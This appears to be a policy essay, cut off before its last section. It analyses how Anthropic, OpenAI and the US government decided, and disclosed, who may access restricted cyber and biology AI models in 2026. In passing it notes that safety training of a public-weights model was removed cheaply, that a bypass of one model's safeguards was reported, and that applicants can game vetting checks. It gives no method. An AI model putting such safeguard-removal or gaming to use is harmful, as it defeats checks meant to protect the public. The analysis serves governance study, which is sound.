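# Should Decisions to Grant or Deny Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities Be Made Public?

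## What an access decision is and which parts of it can be published

A restricted model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a version of one, that its developer or a government keeps from general release because it could help someone cause serious harm. In 2026 the concern is mostly about attacks on computer systems and the making of biological weapons. Some people, such as engineers who defend networks and scientists who develop medicines, have good reasons to use such a model, so somebody has to choose who gets access. An access decision is a decision to admit, refuse, limit or remove a user of a restricted model, or to allow or block the model's release. The decider is the company or public body that makes the decision, and a holder is a person or organisation that is given access.

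How much of these decisions outsiders should be able to read is a separate question from whether the decisions are good, since a decision can be good or bad whether or not it is published. But hospitals, legislators, foreign governments and the applicants all depend on these decisions, and at present they see only parts of them.

### Why developers restrict some models

Software that finds security holes in a company's network is as useful for breaking in as for fixing them. OpenAI says this is why it vets people who want its strongest cybersecurity tools. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, describes the tools as force multipliers for defenders that malicious actors may also exploit, and says that checks on applicants will not prevent all misuse. Daybreak is an access programme, a scheme in which a developer vets applicants and gives some of them access to a restricted model.

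*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes checking the people who use biological AI models, as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. It argues that the alternative, letting everyone in and blocking dangerous answers, works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, and a filter cannot recognise a threat that nobody has seen before. Under the proposal, research institutions would vouch for their own scientists, software would compare the model's output with known sequences, and monitoring would pick up behaviour that did not fit the declared research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* already does something similar, giving selected institutions a less restricted service after weighing, among other things, their biosafety and security controls.

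A restricted model can be the same underlying model that the public uses. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, the two products share one model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations must apply for it. So when Anthropic admits a firm to Mythos, it is mostly loosening the safeguards on that firm's account.

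### Access through the developer's servers

A developer's control over access depends on where the model runs. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer can publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run them, or keep them on its own servers, where users send requests and receive answers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a developer that hosts the model itself can monitor use, cap the number of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. They trace this approach to Shevlane's earlier work on "structured access". Once the weights are public, the developer loses all of these controls over downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat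 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing.

An access decision has force only while the decider, or a company that obeys the decision, holds the model's weights. Most of the records that a public register (a published list of named decisions) would draw on already exist. Anthropic requires users with access through its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption, and both companies collect identity and business details from applicants.

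### Four kinds of decision

The broadest kind of access decision is whether to release a model or hold it back, which affects everyone and may not name anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced, in the document describing its Mythos Preview model, that it would not make the model generally available because of a large jump in ability. It instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing. Governments also make such decisions. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 customers for a new OpenAI model first needed clearance from the US government.

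A decision to admit a user concerns one party and rarely grants access without limits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals may apply. Red Team Access, for organisations only, covers authorised attacks to test systems. The highest, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, and it sets no target for Specialized Access.

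An access decision can combine admission and refusal. If an organisation applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access, Anthropic grants it that lower level and continues to review the rest of the application. This case would be hard to record in a register with the columns "admitted" and "refused".

The remaining kind of access decision is withdrawal, which can have several causes. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI withdraws Daybreak from individuals who switch off the required account security, which is at worst careless. It has also removed access from some accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process, and apologised for the error. A government can also force a company to withdraw access, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026.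 A published list of removals that gave no causes would not distinguish users who abused their access from those who were careless or were affected by a fault in the company's verification process.

### Seven parts

Every one of these decisions comes apart into pieces that a decider can publish or hold back separately.

1. The rule is the test that the decider applies.
2. The application is what the applicant submitted: identity, staff, intended use, evidence.
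3. The grant is the fact that a named party received access, and at what level.
4. The conditions are the limits on that access. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25. OpenAI forbids holders to resell access or build it into products for customers.
5. The refusal or withdrawal is the fact that the decider turned a named party away or removed it.
6. The reasons explain why the rule, applied to this applicant, gave this result.
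7. The totals are counts: how many applied, how many got in, how many lost access.

Even the rule for granting access can be published in more or less detail. Anthropic lists the documents a testing firm should submit, including the accreditations it accepts, but adds that meeting the description does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier description of the programme behind Daybreak, lists identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely as factors, but sets no threshold for any of them. Applicants therefore can't tell from either page exactly what is enough for approval.

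Developers publish unevenly elsewhere as well. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of 15 routes by which academics can get frontier AI, ten of which met the study's criteria for inclusion. Nine programmes stated who was eligible. Six did not state how long access lasted, seven reported no measure of use or outcome, and between five and seven did not make clear who was liable. These programmes are an imperfect guide because they supply AI as research equipment rather than guard a dangerous capability. But the cybersecurity programmes fit the same pattern, since their terms of entry are by far the best documented part.

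### Audiences and timing

"Published" usually means published to everyone, but a decider also has three narrower audiences to consider. The applicant has the most obvious claim to know. Other deciders, such as a rival company or a government department, may be looking at the same applicant. An overseer, such as a legislature, a court or an auditor, can receive the details without passing them on, which is known as confidential reporting.

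Applicants do not always learn more than the public does. OpenAI's help page says that support staff cannot override a failed Daybreak verification or give details of the checks behind it. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes a security researcher, already in Anthropic's programme, who passed the identity check but still received a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. A colleague on the same team got in. OpenAI's representative replied that the programme supported neither retries nor appeals. The researcher concluded that the software had a bug, which may well be right, but nobody outside the company could tell a refusal from a malfunction. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a similar thread, one user reported giving up and moving to a competitor.

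OpenAI gives reasons for some withdrawals of access but withholds them for another kind of decision in the same programme. A holder who loses access over a security setting gets a notice that identifies the requirement at issue and gives steps for reapplying.

Some applications routinely go to more than one decider. Anthropic reviews every request for Specialized Access together with the US government, so the government reads material that the applicant's customers never see.

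A decider can also choose whether to publish before it decides, as soon as it decides, or after a delay. Publishing beforehand makes most sense for the rule, though a decider could also announce pending applications. A delay can let a sensitive fact become outdated before it is published, while still letting people use it to examine the decider's record.

Seven parts of a decision, four audiences and three moments for disclosure make 84 combinations. Many make no sense, such as announcing a refusal before deciding on it, but enough remain that "public or secret?" is too simple a question. Louise Marie Hurel comes closer to a better one in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. She asks who sets the levels of access, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those left out. She accepts that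 some things may need to stay classified for national security, but wants governments and companies to publish what triggers a review and what a "trusted" designation requires, even if they publish the surrounding framework only in part.

### A refusal, part by part

In an invented case, a firm of eight people tests regional hospitals' networks for weaknesses. It applies for access to a cyber model that can turn a suspected flaw into a working attack, because hospitals tend to pay for repairs only when someone has shown that the flaw is real. The decider offers a single level of access, and its rule copies Anthropic's requirements for small testing firms: a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. The firm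 meets every requirement except that only one of its testers has a certificate, and the decider refuses it.

If the decider had published the rule beforehand, the firm would have had another employee take the exam before it applied. But a criminal who wanted to set up a plausible testing company could also have seen the requirement.

The application is probably the most sensitive piece. It contains the names and identity documents of staff, a client's details, and a report that may show, even after redaction, what was wrong with a hospital's network last spring. Most of this is of little use to the public but would be very useful to an attacker. An overseer needs it to check whether the decider read the certificates correctly. Another decider might also want it to catch false claims, for example if the firm claimed eight employees in one application and forty in another.

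A register that listed only grants would still reveal to some people that a firm had been denied access. A hospital that knew its contractor had applied would infer the denial when it didn't find the contractor's name. A stranger could conclude much less, since the firm might never have applied.

The conditions of access matter when the hospital turns to a competitor that was admitted. In Anthropic's programme, approval covers a firm's own systems, and work for clients needs a second approval. If the hospital saw only the word "admitted", it could wrongly assume that the competitor may use the model on the hospital's network.

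If the decider publishes only the refusal, clients may take it as a judgment on the firm's honesty, and attackers learn that certain hospitals rely on a contractor without the strongest tools. Publishing the reason, one missing certificate, would correct the clients' mistake but would not change what attackers learn. Giving the reason to the firm alone lets it fix the problem and apply again. Other reasons could do more harm if published. If the decider had objected to one tester's background check, publishing that reason would come close to naming the tester, since the firm has only eight people.

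Totals are usually safe to publish. If the decider reports that it refused 140 of 400 small testing firms in a quarter, a legislator learns something about how strict the rule is, and nobody learns anything about any particular firm. But if the decider splits the figure by region and type of client, one row may contain a single applicant, which was refused, and anyone who knows the local market can identify the firm.

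Delaying publication changes several of these answers. Publishing a refusal on the day it is made exposes the firm when it is weakest. A year later, the firm may have got its second certificate and become a holder, and the old refusal is then mostly evidence about the decider.

### Safety tests are a different disclosure

Developers already publish a lot about their restricted models, mostly in system cards, which are long documents that report how a model performed in tests. The card for Mythos 5.1, for example, reports that the model beat Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's generally available models, on almost all of the card's cyber tests. These results don't cover decisions about access, so they would not help the hospital firm find out why it was denied access or help a legislator find out who was granted it.

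A test result is also not a rule for releasing the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the biology results in the card for the next version. Graders estimated that the work teams submitted with the model's help would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what higher number would have changed the judgement. Because the pass mark is not public, readers can follow the decision from the published evidence but cannot check it.

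### The arguments for and against publishing

Of the five main arguments about how much a decider should publish, two favour publishing more and three favour publishing less. The accountability argument is that people who can see how a decider chooses can catch its errors, favouritism and inconsistencies. The deterrence argument is that applicants and holders will lie less and misuse their access less if they expect exposure. The first argument for publishing less is information hazard, the risk that arises from spreading true information. A published decision may show attackers whose account is worth stealing or which defenders are poorly equipped. The second is applicant gaming, in which applicants try to pass by changing what their application shows without changing the facts the rule is meant to test. Gaming gets easier the more the decider explains. The third is diplomatic harm, since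 a government may take a public refusal of its companies or agencies as an insult and retaliate.

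## How AI laboratories disclose whom they admit to restricted models

Anthropic and OpenAI each run several access programmes, and they keep different parts of their decisions private. Anthropic publishes detailed rules for its cybersecurity programme but has named almost none of the organisations it has admitted since April 2026. OpenAI's rules are vaguer, but it names more organisations with access, many of which sell security services built on its models. Neither company says on its programme pages how many requests for access it has refused.

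### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give organisations behind widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software before attackers had a model as capable. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve participants: Anthropic itself; the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the networking and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

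The announcement gave no general way to apply. Anthropic sent maintainers of open-source software to a separate programme and told other security professionals that a verification scheme would follow. It promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. In May, an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. That figure helps people judge whether the programme works, but not whether Anthropic picked the right partners.

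On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, again without naming them. It gave a reason for the group as a whole, saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, though this figure was not a threshold for admission. Many of the new members work in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not say how many other organisations also fitted this description.

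*Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners asked for some of this secrecy at the outset because they would be sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic wrote confidentiality protections into its agreements. In May it began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and could share findings, tools and code at their discretion.

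Members of the US Congress had pressed for the change. Quartz (2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. A press release from his office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), called the terms non-disclosure agreements, but Anthropic maintains that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. Gottheimer was mainly concerned with warnings about software flaws, but the new terms also covered partners' names. Since May 2026, each partner has therefore generally been able to choose whether to disclose publicly that it has access.

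### The routes to later Mythos models

Anthropic followed the preview with Mythos 5, then Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, a date given in TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcements collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mention "a small group of vetted partners", then a suspension, then restored access for "a set of US organizations" after the US government approved. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 would also go only to US organisations at first. These descriptions give the type of recipient but no names.

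On 6 October Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models, which gave organisations a public way to apply for access. It also published what each type of applicant should submit. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company's in-house attack-testing team needs several, including evidence of a company security programme, the name of the team's leader, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves every test. Anthropic tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

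Anthropic also announced that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the programme's highest level, which seems inconsistent with its rules for new applicants. Anthropic chose the June members because an attack on their code would do enormous damage. Yet it now tells applicants for Specialized Access that operating critical infrastructure does not qualify them by itself, and that most organisations defending such infrastructure don't need it. New applicants must show that they have authority to test systems of this kind, and must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. A water company that joined in June could therefore receive access that an identical company applying in December would be denied. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid interrupting work in progress, but it gave no reason when it announced the move.

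Anthropic emails refused applicants its decision and lets them reapply after seven days, which it recommends if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. It does not promise to give reasons and does not describe an appeal process. This works well enough for a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but a firm that can't tell which of its documents fell short has to guess. Applicants can't edit an application after submitting it, so they must wait at least a week to try again after each wrong guess.

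Successful applicants learn a little more. Fintable, which joined under the programme's earlier, single-level rules, has published the approval email it received in September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the safeguards on the company's accounts to allow for "the cyber use cases you described". Those use cases were described in the application, so a reader who sees only the email doesn't know what Anthropic approved.

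Anthropic specifies one way to lose access. If a holder of Red Team Access or Specialized Access exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the programme's benefits until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic publishes much less about the biology counterpart, the Life Sciences Verification Program. In August it announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, but it did not name them. Researchers can now apply, but the announcements don't include the tests applicants must pass.

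### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could get fewer refusals on security work by submitting a photograph of a government identity document, which the verification company Persona checked. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, for users with further approval. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, called the April announcement "difficult to follow". In May OpenAI began a limited preview of another model (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026), and it now calls the programme Daybreak.

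Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces how often several general models refuse defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for cybersecurity and covers authorised attacks, though the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. OpenAI publishes a table of which models each level unlocks, so anyone who knows that a firm has Red can look up most of the models it can use. The hospital in the earlier example would learn less if it knew only that Anthropic had admitted a firm.

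The published rule for entry is less complete. OpenAI accepts only organisations for Red and tells individuals that they cannot apply, but it adds that some individuals may have access "as an exception". It does not explain who grants exceptions or why.

An organisation applying to OpenAI must warrant that everything in its application is true and tell the company in writing if anything changes. A false statement counts as a material breach of contract. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, at its sole discretion, to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". Anthropic's equivalent power is narrower as written, because it applies when the company sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company commits to giving notice before using these powers.

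OpenAI's general usage policies, which ConductAtlas reproduces, allow people to appeal if they think the company has enforced its rules wrongly. Yet its representative told the refused researcher on its forum that Trusted Access had no appeals. Both can be true if appeals cover penalties for breaking rules but not refusals of access. An applicant with a clean record would then be unable to appeal a refusal, even though a user accused of abuse could appeal a penalty.

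OpenAI is more open about successful applicants. It has named SpecterOps, US Bank and Zscaler among the participants in Trusted Access, and has disclosed that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government institutes that test AI models. In August it expanded a partner programme for companies that build its models into their own services. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) shows the participants as a picture of logos, and Cyber Daily listed fifteen by name, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI says on its partner page, *Daybreak Defense Network*, that Cisco is validating both Blue and Red in its security scanners, an unusual case of a decider publishing a named holder's level of access.

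OpenAI has also released a total, telling the press that thousands of defenders use Daybreak across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to SecurityBrief Asia. One organisation can have several workspaces, so the number of separate holders may be well below 2,000. Without the number of applications, readers also can't tell whether OpenAI approves nearly every applicant or one in ten.

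### GPT-Rosalind and other biology access

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research, also has two levels of access. Discovery covers everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring, while Research gives access to the newest model for frontier biology. OpenAI decides which level an organisation qualifies for, and moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. In *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI explains how to apply and lets institutions track their applications. It tells people with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their "decision notice", which suggests that a refused laboratory can at least contact someone. OpenAI doesn't say whether the notice gives reasons.

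Only the outline of the admission test is public. OwnYourAI, a vendor, repeats OpenAI's three principles: the research must be beneficial, the organisation must govern and supervise it well, and access must stay controlled and secure. A laboratory could agree with all three and still not know whether it would be admitted.

OpenAI discloses more about one of its two other biology schemes than the other. It publishes the application form and terms for *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants need a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, and those granted access must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. For the Life Science Research Special Access Program, OpenAI tells customers to ask their account representative for an application, so outsiders can't see what the company asks.

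The organisations known to have access to GPT-Rosalind are mostly large companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers in a programme then open only to US enterprises. eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind* adds Novo Nordisk.

### The programmes compared

In the table, "not found" means that the company's pages about the programme don't contain the information, which could still exist elsewhere. Google is a Glasswing partner that also makes its own models. "Not checked" in its row means that the research for this table didn't cover whether it has an access programme or what it publishes.

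| Programme | Entry criteria | Who names holders | Count of refusals | Reasons given to a refused applicant | Appeal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing, until October 2026 | Description of the group, no test | Anthropic named 11 outside partners; others may name themselves | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Detailed, but approval not guaranteed | Mostly the holders | Not found | Decision by email; reasons not promised | Not found; may reapply after seven days | At Anthropic's discretion after a policy violation; no notice promised |
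| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | Factors without thresholds | OpenAI names some; others may name themselves | Not found; 2,000 approvals reported | No details of failed verification checks | None, according to OpenAI's representative | At OpenAI's discretion; no notice promised |
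| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Routes and broad principles | OpenAI and the press name some | Not found | Decision notice, contents not public | Questions allowed; appeal not found | Not found |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Short list of requirements | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | At OpenAI's discretion; no notice promised |
| Google's own models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

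The companies publish the most information about the stage before someone applies. They need to give this information anyway, since clear instructions reduce the number of unsuitable applications their reviewers receive. They publish almost nothing about refusal counts and appeals, information that would mainly help people who want to question the companies' judgement.

### How outsiders fill the gap

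Most of what the public knows about which organisations have access to Anthropic's restricted models comes from those organisations. Cycode, a security company, announced that it had joined the Cyber Verification Program. Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reported the British telecoms company's admission. Mozilla was not on the launch list, but Quartz notes that it publicly credited Mythos with finding flaws in its software. BT is the first British member that the public knows of, but only someone with the full list could confirm that no unnamed British organisation joined earlier.

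Holders can also describe their access in ways that don't match the developer's account. On 3 June the security company Zafran (2026) announced that it was gaining early access to "Mythos-class capabilities" through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic wrote on 21 August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), that the programme had so far covered its Opus and Sonnet models and that Mythos-class access would follow. Zafran may have had an early exception, or may have announced access that it did not yet have. A dated public entry recording the grant and its level would show which, but Zafran's customers have only the two statements.

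Journalists have supplied other names. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a small number of Indian organisations had joined, but it could not name them.

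At least one outsider has tried to list who has access to Mythos. The website described in Product Hunt's *MythosWatch* collects public evidence and labels each entry confirmed, reported, negotiating or blocked, with its sources. These labels are more informative than "admitted" and "refused" because they separate an organisation's own announcement from a newspaper's report. But the site can only include what somebody has already disclosed. Its maker put the original membership at about 52, apparently by adding 12 named and 40 unnamed organisations, which would count Anthropic as a user of its own programme. The error is small, but it shows how outsiders end up estimating membership from press releases.

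Trackers and announcements overrepresent successful applicants, because a security vendor gains customers by announcing that it has access to the best model, while a refused vendor has little reason to disclose the refusal. A reader who relied only on public announcements would learn almost nothing about whom a programme keeps out.

### Why the companies select and name as they do

Anthropic restricts direct access because it thinks the worst risks arise when a malicious person can steer the model. In its August post, it argued that someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert poses much less risk. It therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. This lets Anthropic help more defenders without giving them all direct access. It also makes access harder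 to define, because a hospital may benefit from Mythos through a supplier's tool without appearing on any list of those with access.

OpenAI has argued for wider admission. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI does not think it should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves, and that it hoped to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI's first principle is to widen access through objective criteria and methods, such as strong identity checks. An identity check is fairly objective, but the other factors OpenAI weighs have no published thresholds and leave much more to its judgement. OpenAI still decides centrally who gets its strongest tools, even if it approves many more people.

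The difference in naming probably has more to do with who holds access than with any commitment to openness. OpenAI's partners sell services and need customers to know about them. Anthropic's June group included operators of power and water systems, for which publicity has little benefit and may attract attackers. The eleven outside partners that Anthropic named at launch were mostly large technology companies. Three of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were also launch partners for Daybreak, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. BT is an exception, since it runs critical networks but is publicly known to be a member.

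Critics object more to undisclosed admission criteria than to undisclosed names. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, complained that Anthropic had not published its criteria for Glasswing membership. The October rules partly address this complaint, because new applicants can now read what Anthropic wants to see, but they don't help organisations that Anthropic passed over in April or June find out why.

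A related worry is that Anthropic alone decides whom to admit. In another article, Tech Jacks Solutions noted that Anthropic had disclosed no outside oversight body for Glasswing and that it competes with the parent companies of several partners. The launch list includes Google, which is some evidence that Anthropic does not shut out its rivals. But some rivals could have asked and been turned away, and Anthropic has published nothing that would show this.

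In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, asks who defines a "legitimate" user, pointing in particular to researchers outside Western institutions. The public record supports this concern. GPT-Rosalind opened to US enterprises first, its academic plan is still for laboratories at US universities, and Mythos 5.1 began with US organisations. Glasswing's expansion to more than 15 countries is evidence against it, but Anthropic did not list the countries, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the new members are in poorer ones.

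In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent body of companies and public institutions "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. It did not say whether that body would also decide who gets access to the model.

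## How the US government decided access to frontier models in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. That summer the US government began deciding too. It ordered Anthropic to cut off users, approved a list of organisations that could regain access, asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and wrote a procedure for reviewing future models. The main documents it published were an executive order and a short press release. The public learned most of the rest from Anthropic, from letters that reporters obtained, and from unnamed officials and executives.

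### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Anyone can read it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave several agencies until 1 August to do two things.

The agencies had to build "a classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

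They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether an unreleased model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

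The public could therefore see who would decide and in roughly what sequence, but not what test they would apply. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or give any criteria for choosing one. The closest it comes is a separate instruction to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long early access can last, so a developer and the government could keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. The article also cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which noticed the missing criteria and urged companies to approach the agencies early. The advice was sensible, but it favours companies that already have contacts in Washington.

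### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the American nonprofit Protect Democracy. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mythos 5 had few users, but Fable 5 was a general product, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

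The Commerce Department didn't publish the letter. It was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department sends such notices fairly regularly and keeps them private, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Anthropic announced the order the same evening. The following Monday, a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, described the letter's contents. Bloomberg published the letter itself on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The public therefore could not read the order, which had taken a widely used product offline, until four days after it was issued.

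### Who could check the reason

Even Anthropic, which received the order, had to infer the government's reasons for it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given their evidence only orally. It understood the concern to be a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. It had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis for the order, and it argued that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability. It could not tell whether the government had other evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

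In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead emphasized that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported a third account, from the administration, that Amazon had raised concerns about the models and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. All three accounts could be true, since a weakness in a model matters more if a hostile military can use it. But they point to different remedies. Anthropic could repair a safeguard, but it would need much stricter identity checks to keep out foreign intelligence services.

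Customers had to rely on Anthropic's account and, after a few days, press reports. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). By then the letter was public, so lawyers could at least examine its legal basis. The Harvard Law Review essay pointed out that the department had cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied it to all foreign nationals, and had not explained which military uses the models made possible. The essay also doubted that answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the weights. Outsiders could make these criticisms only because they had the letter's text, and they had no comparable way to examine the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written the day before Bloomberg published the letter,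 found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, and the letter did little to clarify them.

Anthropic's rivals wanted to know whether they might be next. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government was either treating similar models differently or relying on evidence that Anthropic hadn't seen. Just Security reported speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had already designated a supply-chain risk in February. It suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps that would resolve it, and the likelihood that other models had similar problems. The department might have had a good reason to treat Anthropic differently, but by keeping any such reason private, it gave up the easiest way to answer the charge of favouritism.

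Congress was not much better informed. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They said they were relying on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts", and first asked him to confirm which law he had used. They also asked what evidence supported the finding, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified session if necessary, so they would have accepted some of this information in confidence.

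In July, lawmakers were still asking what the decision was based on. They questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nobody outside the government had a copy of the evaluation to compare with Anthropic's account.

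Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was required. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. Secrecy towards the public would be less worrying if several departments had examined the evidence and had been able to object.

### The partial return

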